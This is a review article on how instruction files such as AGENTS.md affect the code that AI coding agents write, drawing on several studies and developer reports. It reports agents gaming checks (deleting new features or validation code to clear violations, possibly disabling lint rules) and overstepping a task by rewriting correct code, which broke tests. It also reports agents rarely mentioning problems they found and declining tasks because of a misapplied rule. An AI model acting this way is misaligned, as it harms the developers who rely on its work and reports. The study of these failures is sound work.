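Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested newer models on 40 small Python projects, built so that the instruction file asked for one convention and the code used another. For example, the file might ask for messages with `print` while every module used a logging library. Each of the 16 kinds of convention appeared in both directions, so a model's own preference couldn't explain the overall result. Each agent added a feature to every project four times, twice with an ordinary setup and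 twice with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file. That sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if the code and the documentation disagreed, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | Codex, GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file, ordinary setup | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, ordinary setup | 7.5% | 0.8% |
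| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, ordinary setup | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, ordinary setup | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Overall, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time but usually followed the file anyway, leaving the project with two ways of doing the same thing. In a quarter of its runs, Codex rewrote correct existing code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of the 20. With the extra sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

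Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the harness delivers the two sources. The instruction file reaches the model as a user message, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The effect of the extra sentence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Xu and Wu never delivered the same code by another route. The behaviour may also have a simpler explanation. The file and the code differ in the same way whether a team has just adopted a new convention or has forgotten to update its file, and the feature requests didn't indicate which had happened.

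This ambiguity makes the extra sentence less useful. In the project that is removing MUI, agents that followed the sentence would keep importing MUI, because the existing code does. Xu and Wu tested only cases in which the file was out of date. Ghimire and Damian's examples suggest that with dependency rules, the rule is often current and the code is out of date.

Agents also follow written rules over conflicting code less consistently in practice than in these experiments. *ContextCov* (2026), a paper on turning instructions into automatic checks, describes agents that imitate local code that conflicts with a documented standard. The experiments used short tasks and a few clear conventions, and McMillan's results suggest that adherence falls as a session goes on.

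### Outdated commands and paths

If an instruction file names a folder that no longer exists, the agent finds out when it tries to use the folder. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of outdated instructions. They took three outdated lines from real projects and had Claude Code fix 22 bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted. They did 732 runs in total, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

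| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path: line unchanged | Line deleted | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line when their task called for it. Every bug fix in the first project ended with a test run, so almost every agent tried the old command. No task in the last project required the misplaced file, and no agent looked for it.

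The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the file contained, so the pass rate showed no harm. But Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the correct one, though this difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The outdated command pointed to a folder that had moved, so it ran no tests, but the shell still reported success because of how the agents had shortened the command's output. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

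Mehtiyev and colleagues call this documentation debt because an outdated line adds a few calls to every session that uses it until someone makes the small edit needed to correct it. At two extra calls per session, a hundred such sessions would waste about 200 calls. In the 133 runs that used an old path, agents mentioned the problem in their final reply only 21 times. No reply suggested correcting the line, and no agent edited the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Their task was only to fix a bug, so they might have corrected the file if asked.

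The study didn't measure code quality, and none of its tasks involved adding a component, so it doesn't show whether an outdated procedure makes agents put new code in the wrong place. Misplaced code would matter more to a project's structure than a few wasted calls.

### Common faults in instruction files

Other faults are visible in the text of the file itself. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists six, taken from 14 articles of advice for developers. The team looked for these faults in the instruction files of 100 popular repositories. A language model flagged four of them and a researcher checked each case. Simple counts identified the other two, which were overlong files and unchanged files.

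| Fault | Files affected |
|---|---|
| Repeats rules that a linter or formatter already checks | 58 (62 flagged) |
| Has at least 200 lines | 42 |
| Contains instructions for rare tasks that belong in a separate file | 29 (35 flagged) |
| Has not changed since its first commit | 24 |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 16 (28 flagged) |
| Refers to other documents without saying what they are for | 14 (16 flagged) |

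Only nine files had none of these faults. But dos Santos and colleagues didn't run any agents, so the table shows how often files depart from common advice, not how much damage results. The most frequent fault, repeating a lint rule, mainly wastes context space as long as the copy matches the linter's settings.

Contradictory instructions affect code quality most directly. In the file for inkline, a library of interface components, one instruction places components in `packages/ui/components` and another places new ones in `packages/components`. An agent can't follow both, and if it chooses differently from one session to the next, components end up in two folders. A later agent that searches only one of them may then write a duplicate. About 81% of the files with contradictions had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all files. McMillan found that length doesn't make agents ignore a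 particular rule, but it may still matter, because a developer can more easily add a rule to a long file without noticing that it contradicts an older one.

The unchanged files are at most a warning sign that rules are outdated. dos Santos and colleagues were looking for agent-generated files that nobody had revised, but they counted every file with a single commit, so some may be handwritten. Some may also still be accurate. However, all 24 projects had kept changing their code, two of them with more than 1,500 commits. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues likewise found that most configuration files in company repositories never changed after the first commit.

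### What a team can do about it

When a rule and the code disagree, a team first has to decide which is right. If the code is right, deleting the rule is better than keeping it, and correcting it is better still. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, agents always chose the better form with an accurate standard, a third of the time without a standard, and never with an outdated one. Mehtiyev and colleagues also found that correcting outdated commands and paths works better than deleting them. Some agents guessed the old folder even after the line naming it was gone, and Sonnet needed as many tool calls without a test command as with the outdated one.

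The best time to correct a rules file is in the commit that changes the code. Ghimire and Damian found that people usually fixed an outdated path at once or left it for weeks. More than half of the paths that became outdated did so within a month of being added to the file, so a review once or twice a year would come too late for most.

If a rule is right but the code doesn't follow it yet, developers should note that in the file. Ghimire and Damian advise them to mark goals as goals and to state the current exceptions and the direction of change. A date also helps. Nobody has tested whether agents use dates, but a developer who finds 107 forbidden imports and a rule dated two years ago has reason to ask whether the migration is still going on.

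The file should also name the code that agents ought to copy, because otherwise they copy whatever is nearest. An example isn't enough by itself, as the 38 successes in 60 runs show, so the rule should add that the new form takes precedence. An invented rule for a project that is replacing one date library, moment, with another, date-fns, could combine these points:

```
Dates (goal, added 3 November 2026; delete when no file imports moment)

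- New code uses date-fns, even where the code around it uses moment.
- Copy the approach in src/invoices/format-date.ts.
- Leave older files as they are unless the task is to convert them.
```

The line about older files is meant to prevent the kind of rewrite Codex made in Xu and Wu's experiment. Anyone can use a search to check whether the condition for deleting the rule is met.

A team can also have its agents look for outdated rules. In Xu and Wu's experiment, both agents reported conflicts in every run when the extra sentence asked them to. Without that sentence, Codex rarely mentioned them. During a migration, a team could ask for these reports without telling agents to favor the existing code, although Xu and Wu tested the two requests only together.

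## Reports from developers and from the makers of coding agents

Developers who describe their own projects often say that a rule file improved their agents' code, mainly in style and small habits. Several of them still report duplicated helpers and awkward abstractions. The makers of coding agents have had similar experiences with their system prompts. In April 2026, Anthropic removed a line from Claude Code's system prompt after four days because the line had lowered performance on a coding evaluation.

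### What developers value and what they write

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, surveyed 99 developers and collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects. The projects used code editors built around a language model, such as Cursor and Kiro, and according to their descriptions, AI had written most or all of the code. About half of the projects had a single contributor, and 60% had fewer than 50 commits. The rules date from October 2025 or earlier, and the survey ran until April 2026.

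The developers rated 25 kinds of rule from 1 to 5 for importance. Rules about system architecture got the highest average rating, 4.25, but made up only 2.7% of the rules in the projects. Workflow conventions, such as the steps to follow before a commit, were the most common kind at 9.3% but got one of the lowest ratings. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers write rules about whatever causes visible trouble in daily work, and that a design is harder to put into a short instruction.

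The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The average ratings ranged only from 3.61 to 4.25, and no kind of rule deviated significantly from the overall relationship between importance and frequency. A project also has just one architecture, which may take a few sentences to describe, while its workflow can fill a page.

Another 254 rules (3.5%) set standards for code quality. One of them requires a cyclomatic complexity below 10 and a duplication rate under 5%. An agent can't tell by reading a few files whether a project's duplication is 4% or 6%, so the duplication limit does little unless the agent also runs a program that measures it.

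### Adding a rule after each mistake

Almost half of the developers (48) said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake, and 71 said they have an AI draft the rules and then refine them. They could choose more than one answer. When Cai and colleagues asked why they change existing rules, 78% chose correcting the AI's errors.

Corrections appear much less often in the projects' histories than in the survey answers. Cai and colleagues found 1,540 changes to rules and could identify the reason for 511 of them. Only 32 of these, or 6%, were corrections, while more than half extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background information. Cai and colleagues think developers remember corrections better because errors are frustrating. But the two percentages also measure different things, since a developer who corrected one error all year could still choose that answer in the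 survey, while the history includes every change. Developers may also leave the agent's mistake out of the commit message, and then the change would have no identifiable reason.

Cai and colleagues report that developers usually respond to an error by adding a prohibition. This is plausible, but the histories are poor evidence for it. Although 22 of the 32 corrections added a rule, the researchers had classed changes as corrections partly because they introduced a prohibition. Developers rarely removed obsolete or redundant rules, doing so in only nine of the 511 changes.

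### Whether code follows a rule better after an update

Cai and colleagues also checked whether code followed 160 rules better after developers had added or edited them. For each rule, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged up to five commits before the change and five after it. These are some of the results:

| Kind of rule | Followed before the change | Followed after the change |
|---|---|---|
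| Dependency management | 33.3% | 98.2% |
| Code style | 70.0% | 77.2% |
| System architecture | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Project documentation | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| All 160 rules | 49.1% | 72.1% |

The overall gain of 23 points is large, but much of it may not come from agents obeying the rules. Compliance jumped to 76% in the commit that changed the rule, then fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits afterwards. A team that switches to a new package manager, for example, will probably change the code and the rule together as part of the same decision. The agent may also have read the new rule before the commit. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the agent's obedience from the developers' own edits.

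The result also covers only rules that a simple script could check, not ones that need judgement.

Of the 99 developers in Cai and colleagues' survey, 79 said that maintaining rules had improved their code quality beyond formatting. Eighteen chose the answer that the AI often ignored the rules or that the rules had harmful side effects. The survey invited only people who had committed changes to rule files, and about one in twenty replied, so developers who had tried rules and given up are probably underrepresented.

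### What developers saw in their own projects

A report from one project can show that a failure or a fix occurs, but not how often. It seldom establishes the cause, because the model, the tasks and the developer's habits tend to change along with the rules.

Sanglard (2026) reports favourably on using an instruction file and publishes the whole file in *My agent.md to improve LLM-assisted code quality*. In January 2026, a language model wrote a complex data structure for Sanglard and found an obscure bug in a library, but the code had no comments or structure. In March, Sanglard began reviewing the code with the agent during each session, asking for changes such as shorter function names and named constants in place of unexplained numbers. The code became much better, but Sanglard had to make the same requests in every new session, so he started adding each repeated request to the instruction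 file.

The file now has rules against deep nesting and against changes to unrelated code. It also has architecture rules, including one that allows each layer of a program to communicate only with the layer directly below it. Sanglard reports that the file has considerably improved the agent's output, but still reads all the code and asks for many changes, now mostly to architecture and design rather than style.

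The first big improvement came from Sanglard's review comments, before the file existed. The file may mainly have saved Sanglard from repeating them. Newer models released during those months may also explain part of the change. The file has no rule about reusing existing functions, so Sanglard's experience doesn't show whether such a rule works.

Sanglard also sees quality drop as a session gets longer, which fits the decline in adherence that McMillan measured. Sanglard responds by telling the agent to reload the file or by starting a new session for each feature.

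*What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a 2026 post on John D. Cook's blog, is more critical. Its writer used Codex with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, mostly for Python, and with a simple AGENTS.md file. Many flaws remained:

- The agent commonly wrote two or three times as much code as necessary.
- It wrote similar but slightly different helper functions in different modules.
- It gave functions 10 to 20 arguments when it could have grouped them into one object.
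- It built abstractions that didn't fit the subject of the program.
- It didn't think to split a file, even one with more than 10,000 lines.

In one session, the agent spent half an hour writing a few hundred lines, and the writer then needed four hours to get it to shorten and simplify them. But when the writer asked GPT-5.6, at its Ultra setting, to look closely at a hard problem, it produced a good design. The writer says that better instruction files are helping and expects them to fix many of these flaws. The post therefore shows that the flaws can persist despite a simple instruction file, but it doesn't show that they would persist despite specific rules against them.

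Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, and Cristina Poncela Cubeiro describe similar problems at their company, Earendil, in their conference talk *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (2026). They explain how small workarounds add up. If a program can't read its configuration file, an agent may add default values so that the program keeps running, even though it should stop. As such code accumulates, the agent misses relevant files and writes a second version of something that already exists. When Poncela Cubeiro refactored an assistant program, the code for each main stage was fairly orderly, but between the stages agents had added type conversions and stored information where it didn't belong.

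The team doesn't rely on agents to follow AGENTS.md. Its review tool checks for clear violations of the file, and the developer can send these back to the agent along with ordinary bugs. Lint rules enforce much of the rest. Poncela Cubeiro has also noticed that agents do better in libraries than in complete products. A library has a narrower purpose, while the effect of a change in a product may depend on permissions, billing and other parts that the agent hasn't read.

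Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, argues that a line in AGENTS.md can prevent a particular kind of error, but only after the developer has seen the agent make it. A team that merges thousands of lines without reading them won't know which rule to write, so its rules may not keep up with the codebase's decay. This is a weakness of adding rules only after mistakes, particularly for duplication, which is hard to notice in a single change.

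Zechner blames duplication and needless abstraction on the agent's limited view of the code. The larger the codebase, the more existing code its searches miss. That can't be the only cause, because the agents in RepoReuse opened almost all of their own earlier functions and still rewrote many of them.

Dax Raad, who created the open-source coding agent OpenCode, warns that agents lower the standard for what ships and discourage refactoring, without making teams faster (Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*). If developers stop refactoring, rules that make each change a little cleaner may only delay the decay, as the quality prompts mostly did in SlopCodeBench. The developer Neil Kakkar writes in *agentic debt* that after a cleanup, the agent could reason about the code better and later changes became faster.

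Developers also disagree about how many rules an agent can handle. In online discussions, some say that agents work without trouble through review checklists of as many as 200 points, including a check for duplicated code. Others find that agents ignore even two short instructions, such as one never to commit without permission, and suspect that agents skip many points on a long list without anyone noticing. Both accounts could be accurate, because working through the checklist is the whole task when an agent reviews finished code, but an agent writing code has to apply the rules while solving a different problem.

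### How one developer's rules accumulated

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) draws on a much more systematic record than the other developers kept. Over six weeks in September and October 2026, three agent tools worked on a personal repository under the same rules. The repository contains plain text documents and small Python scripts for a job search, language study and administrative deadlines, so the record shows how rules accumulate but not how they affect the structure of a software product.

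The policy was to record every agent failure that could happen again, together with its fix. Of the 118 recorded failures, 23 led to a new or edited written rule and 38 to a fix in code or configuration, such as an automatic check. In the other 57 cases, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi only corrected the affected document.

The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur in 8. The other 71 were undecided. These numbers overstate how often fixes failed, because a recurrence counted immediately, while a fix counted as successful only after at least seven days without a recurrence. The most common failure was outdated documentation, with 48 cases, although 35 of those came from a single day of audits.

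AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to a peak of 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that limited its length. The file shrank, but the check didn't limit how many rules someone had to maintain, because rules moved into other files that agents load for particular tasks or folders. The total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual cleanup reduced it to 11,877, but by the end of the six weeks it was back up to 15,122, about three times the original amount.

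Some of the safeguards caused problems. A script that blocked dangerous commands also blocked a harmless edit to a document that quoted one. A background process that kept copies of the repository up to date sometimes caused conflicts while agents were working.

To find out whether old fixes were still necessary, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the repository to its state just before each of five fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then repeated the original task three times without the fix and three times with it:

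| Failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated counts in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined the task) |
| Quoting a decision that had since been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| An em dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Deleting unsaved notes with a git command | Blocked command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
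| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules may outlast the failures that prompted them, because newer models no longer make the same mistakes. The evidence for this is thin for written rules, since only the test with the reversed decision removed one and got a usable result from Sonnet 5.5. If the agent made that mistake in 30% of runs, it would still avoid it in three straight runs about a third of the time ($0.7^3 = 0.34$). The original failures had also occurred with other models, so the replays don't show that an upgrade fixed them.

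The rule about time estimates was tested on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made no difference. With or without the rule, the model overestimated the time by at least a factor of two in two of three runs.

The declined runs show how one rule can interfere with unrelated work. Another instruction told agents to put off work on tools when a deadline was close. The replays used old files but the current date, so past deadlines looked urgent, and Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in 7 of 30 runs. The test setup caused this problem, but a team could cause a similar one by forgetting to remove a temporary rule about an upcoming release.

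Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends noting which model prompted each rule and setting a date to retest it. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Asking an agent to look for outdated statements is less dependable. A single audit by Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known errors in the documentation, and nine audits by three models all missed the same 12. The audits were much better at finding statements that contradicted another current file than statements that could be shown to be wrong only from the project's history.

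### Quality rules in system prompts

Claude Code's system prompt has contained rules against over-engineering. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes system prompts captured from Claude Code in 2026. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the prompt had 2,094 words and included "don't add abstractions" and "don't add error handling". With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had cut the prompt from 2,686 words to 830, or 514 with the memory feature off.

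A developer's instruction file is thus added to a different set of rules depending on the model. With Sonnet 5, a line against needless abstraction repeats a rule already in the system prompt, so it may change little. The same line could have a larger effect on a model with a shorter prompt, or no effect if that model already avoids needless abstraction. An experiment with one model is therefore a poor guide to how the rule will work with another.

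Every change to Claude Code's system prompt needs approval from the person responsible for the prompt, according to the interview Willison published. Cat Wu of Anthropic said the team still isn't completely confident that a given change improves the results. The team uses outside evaluations and a larger internal set, and adds tests for habits that users complain about, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Complaints are unlikely to lead to a test for slightly worse abstractions, because users may not notice them for months.

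Anthropic doesn't rely on the prompt alone for its own code. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, as saying production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a human. He lists lint rules, tests, automated reviews and automated refactoring among the company's safeguards, and warns that the code can otherwise become "a mess that is hard to maintain".

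### A length limit that lowered coding performance

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt change that went wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write long messages, so Anthropic added length limits to the system prompt when it released the model on 16 April 2026. One instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Another limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

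Two instructions in Claude Code's prompt set length limits. Neither concerned code, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of performance. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

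Anthropic doesn't explain how the limits did harm, but it says the model's long messages make it smarter on hard problems. A model with less room to write between steps may therefore plan less carefully.

The complaints began in early March, and the prompt wasn't their main cause. Anthropic also traced them to a lower default reasoning effort, set on 4 March, and a bug introduced on 26 March that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. A developer who saw worse code that spring couldn't have told which change was responsible. The 3% drop is better evidence than the complaints because it came from removing particular lines of the prompt. But Anthropic doesn't say what the evaluation measured, so the drop may reflect failed tasks rather than code that was harder to maintain.

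Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually. It also added a line to its CLAUDE.md file to make sure a change meant for one model applies only to that model.

Few developers could detect a side effect this small in their own instruction files. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks and a new rule lowers that to 67%. If attempts are independent, a developer would need about 3,750 runs with the rule and as many without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer can use a few replays like Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's to detect that a rule makes an agent refuse its task, but not that it makes the agent slightly worse at programming.

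## Rules turned into automatic checks

Some developers back up their instruction files with automatic checks, such as lint rules and tests, which detect broken rules without relying on the model. In *Guidelines and Guardrails Belong in Git*, the developer Allen Pike (2026) distinguishes guidelines, which steer an agent in advance, from guardrails, which send it back after a mistake. For example, a team can tell its agents not to write 10,000-line files, or it can use a script to reject such files before they reach the shared repository. Pike recommends turning written rules into checks wherever practical, because checks are more reliable than prompting and far cheaper. He says both guidelines and guardrails belong in the repository, so that they also apply to colleagues' agents.

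In experiments from 2026, agents fixed most of the violations that a program reported to them. The code didn't always improve as much, because agents sometimes satisfied a check without achieving the rule's purpose.

### From a sentence to an error message

*ContextCov* describes two ways agents break a clear rule. In omission, the agent doesn't attend to the rule, for example because the context is very long. In override, the agent imitates nearby code or takes the shortest route through the task, even though the rule forbids it.

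An error message could help in both cases. It appears just after the violation and names the file and line, so the agent is less likely to overlook the rule. The task also isn't finished until the check passes, so breaking the rule is no longer the quickest way to finish it.

Suppose the instruction file of a Python project says, "Client code must not import server code." A developer could turn this invented rule into a test:

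```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

def test_client_does_not_import_server():
    errors = []
    for path in Path("client").rglob("*.py"):
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
            if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
                modules = [item.name for item in node.names]
            elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
                modules = [node.module or ""]
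            else:
                continue
            for module in modules:
                if module.split(".")[0] == "server":
                    errors.append(f"{path}:{node.lineno} imports {module}")
    advice = (
        "Client code must not import server code.\n"
        "Move code that both sides need to shared/ and import it from there."
    )
    assert not errors, "\n".join(errors + [advice])
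```

The test reads every import in the client folder and fails if one refers to the server folder. If an agent imports the server's price calculation into the checkout page, the test output will include this message:

```
client/checkout.py:12 imports server.prices
Client code must not import server code.
Move code that both sides need to shared/ and import it from there.
```

Without the last line, the agent might copy the price calculation into the client folder, which would pass the test but duplicate the code.

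Even this simple test wrongly rejects `from .server import connect`, which imports from `server.py` inside the client folder. It also misses a client file that reaches the server through a shared file.

Red Hat (2026) uses both written rules and automatic checks for its Hybrid Cloud Console. An AGENTS.md file of about 200 lines lists which folders may import from which, and four custom lint rules, a few hundred lines of code in total, enforce the most important boundaries.

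### How ContextCov writes the checks

Writing a check for every rule by hand takes time. *ContextCov* presents a tool that uses language models to do most of this work:

1. The tool splits the instruction file into separate rules and records the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" therefore doesn't become a rule for the whole project.
2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own.
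3. The model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, source code, architecture that a program can test, and architecture that requires judgement.
4. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, writes a short Python program for each rule that a program can test. For rules that require judgement, it writes criteria for a reviewing model.
5. The tool saves the checks in a file, where developers can edit them or switch them off.
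6. While the agent works, the tool intercepts its commands, examines its code and returns any violations as error messages.

The paper illustrates this with the instruction file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor:

| Rule | Method of checking | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Never use `npm run compile` | Intercept the command | Block it and refer the agent to the output of the build task |
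| Put parentheses around a function's parameter only when necessary | Search the code's syntax | Give the file, line and correction |
| Put files in `workbench/` into one of four subfolders | Examine the file's path | List the permitted subfolders |
| Do not use another component's storage keys | Ask a reviewing model | Warn the agent without blocking it |

The rule about subfolders shows how a check can become stricter than its source. The passage in VS Code's file describes the four subfolders but doesn't say they are the only ones allowed. In the paper's scenario, existing code is in a fifth subfolder, `workbench/common/`, which the check would reject. The tool deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly, on the grounds that developers can correct a false alarm but may never notice a missed violation.

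### How well the checks worked

The benchmark used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The 12 projects had no instruction files, so a language model wrote them from contributor guides, lint settings and test configurations. GPT-5.2 attempted every task under three conditions: with the file alone, with comments from a reviewing model (Claude Opus 4.5), and with the generated checks. With the reviewer or the checks, the agent could revise its work up to five times.

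| | Final changes without violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File and reviewing model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The 88.3% comes from the same checks that the agent was trying to satisfy. It shows that agents clear the errors they receive, which isn't quite the same as following the rules as developers meant them. When people examined 384 of the violations that the checks reported in existing code, only 82.8% were real.

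The figure for the reviewing model is doubtful. The paper gives the same numbers, 151 of 300 changes and an average of 1.01 violations, for a different measure, in which the reviewer itself judged the finished changes. One set may be a copying error.

The gain in solved tasks is also uncertain. The agent solved 22 tasks only with the checks and 9 only without them (p = 0.031), but the paper made three such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. The result does make it unlikely that the checks greatly reduce correctness. Many of the rules had little to do with maintainability, since 296 of the 788 checks concerned commands.

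### Which quality goals a program can check

| Goal | What a program can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts of the program | Forbidden imports | Parts that depend on each other through stored data |
| Short files | Number of lines | Whether the code was divided sensibly |
| Simple functions | Cyclomatic complexity | Whether the smaller functions are easier to understand |
| No duplication | Passages with similar text or syntax | Different code that does the same job |
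| Abstractions that fit the subject | Very little | Refunds stored as negative invoices |

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) defines the four types into which programmers usually divide duplicated code, or clones. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, while Type 2 clones also differ in names or fixed values. Type 3 clones have added, removed or changed statements. Type 4 clones do the same job with dissimilar code, so they are the hardest for a program to find.

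*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that coding agents write more Type 4 clones than human developers do. Yet human reviewers responded less negatively to the agents' pull requests than to those from humans, so review may not catch the clones that a detector misses.

No published experiment seems to have given a coding agent a clone detector's reports. Such reports would help an agent that had never found the existing function. They might help less when an agent has read the function and still rewrites it, as Ma and colleagues observed.

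### Feedback on complexity and lint warnings

The best evidence on a single quality measure comes from Chapados and colleagues, who added measurements to their written reminder in some SlopCodeBench runs. They listed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and asked the agent to bring each one down to that limit. In these runs, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models.

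Agents brought 94% to 97% of the listed functions within the limit, compared with 4% to 18% of the over-limit functions they edited when given only the reminder. The list had no detectable effect on correctness. The combined estimate was a gain of 0.3 percentage points in hidden tests passed (95% interval −1.2 to +1.8). However, the reminder never mentioned the limit of 6, so some of the improvement may come from stating a number, which an instruction file could also do.

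General lint feedback has a weaker record. Kadam (2026) tested it in *Beyond Passing Tests* with four models, mostly on small, self-contained tasks. After each attempt, a feedback loop gave the model up to three findings from analysis tools, and the model revised its code. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the public tests and had fewer findings. With four calls to the model, the loop produced 61% to 64% fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines than a single attempt.

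To see whether the feedback was worth the extra calls, Kadam also had each model write four independent solutions. A program discarded those that failed the public tests and chose the one with the least serious findings. The feedback loop left fewer issues than this method, but a judging model rated the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower for readability and maintainability, on a scale from 1 to 5. Human ratings showed no clear difference. On DeepSWE, a set of larger tasks in real repositories, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of tasks in a single attempt and 66.2% with the loop. The other three models showed no clear change.

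A general written instruction did no better. When each model was called only once, adding a sentence about quality raised maintainability issues by 4 to 7 per thousand lines. The tasks already stated a quality requirement without that sentence.

*Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes a test closer to ordinary maintenance. Agents would get static-analysis feedback on repository tasks, with and without an explicit goal of resolving the issue and fixing any new warnings. The proposal dates from August and has no results yet.

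### Feedback on a project's own rules

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested rules that ordinary linters don't know. The study planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a convention or an architecture rule, for example by having the data layer import a web route. Claude Code tried to repair each pull request five times on its own and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair. These are the shares of runs in which the agent fixed every defect, kept the feature and left code that compiled:

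| Model | On its own | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure, and the comparison favours the checker. The checker already had each project's rules, while agents on their own usually had to work them out from the code because only four of the projects had instruction files. Agents given the checker's findings could also use a second session. The experiment therefore shows that agents can repair a violation once they know where it is, but not that a check works better than the same rule in AGENTS.md. ContextCov's benchmark tests this more directly, because every agent had the instruction file.

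Nine free analysis tools with their standard settings found only 8 of the 31 defects. Several of these tools accept custom rules, but someone has to write them.

General-purpose reviewing models have helped little where no program can do the checking. In Wynter's experiment, comments from GitHub Copilot's code review did not significantly change the repair rate for either of the two models tested. Kadam found that code revised after comments from a reviewing model had more maintainability issues than the best of four independent solutions, though it was less complex for two of the four models. None of these reviewers was specifically assigned to search for existing functions that did the same thing as the new code, so a specialised reviewer might do better.

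### Code that satisfies the check

An agent can meet a complexity limit by cutting a long function into pieces. To see how much of the improvement came from this, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion, counting every function with a single caller as part of that caller. For three of the four models, only 9% to 14% of the reduction on SlopCodeBench remained. The number of branches also fell by 14% to 16%, so the agents did more than rearrange the code. Splitting also helped in 17 of the 20 largest reductions that the researchers read, where it produced named parts that developers could test separately.

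Improving one measure can also worsen another. When the feedback listed untested lines instead of complex functions, erosion on SlopCodeBench rose for the same three models.

In Wynter's experiment, agents sometimes removed a violation by deleting the new feature. When CodeAssure reported deleted files to the agent, as it normally does, Haiku deleted the feature in 7 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 2 and Fable in none. With the report switched off, the counts were 19, 29 and 17. But the report didn't cover deletions inside a file, and some agents satisfied a layering rule by removing a validation function that the pull request had added.

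Agents can also treat a checker's list of errors as complete. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked a new argument, and the checker reported only one. Haiku usually fixed that call and stopped, although without the checker it had fixed all four every time. An agent may also add a comment that disables a lint rule, so a team should run the checks again somewhere the agent can't change them.

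### False alarms, running costs and upkeep

A person can dismiss a false alarm, but an agent may change correct code to make the error go away. A reliable check can prevent unnecessary edits. On five pull requests without defects, Wynter's agents made unnecessary code edits in 64% to 100% of runs when asked to review the changes themselves. With the checker, which reported nothing, they left the code alone in every run. The instructions also differed, so the checker may not be the only reason for the improvement.

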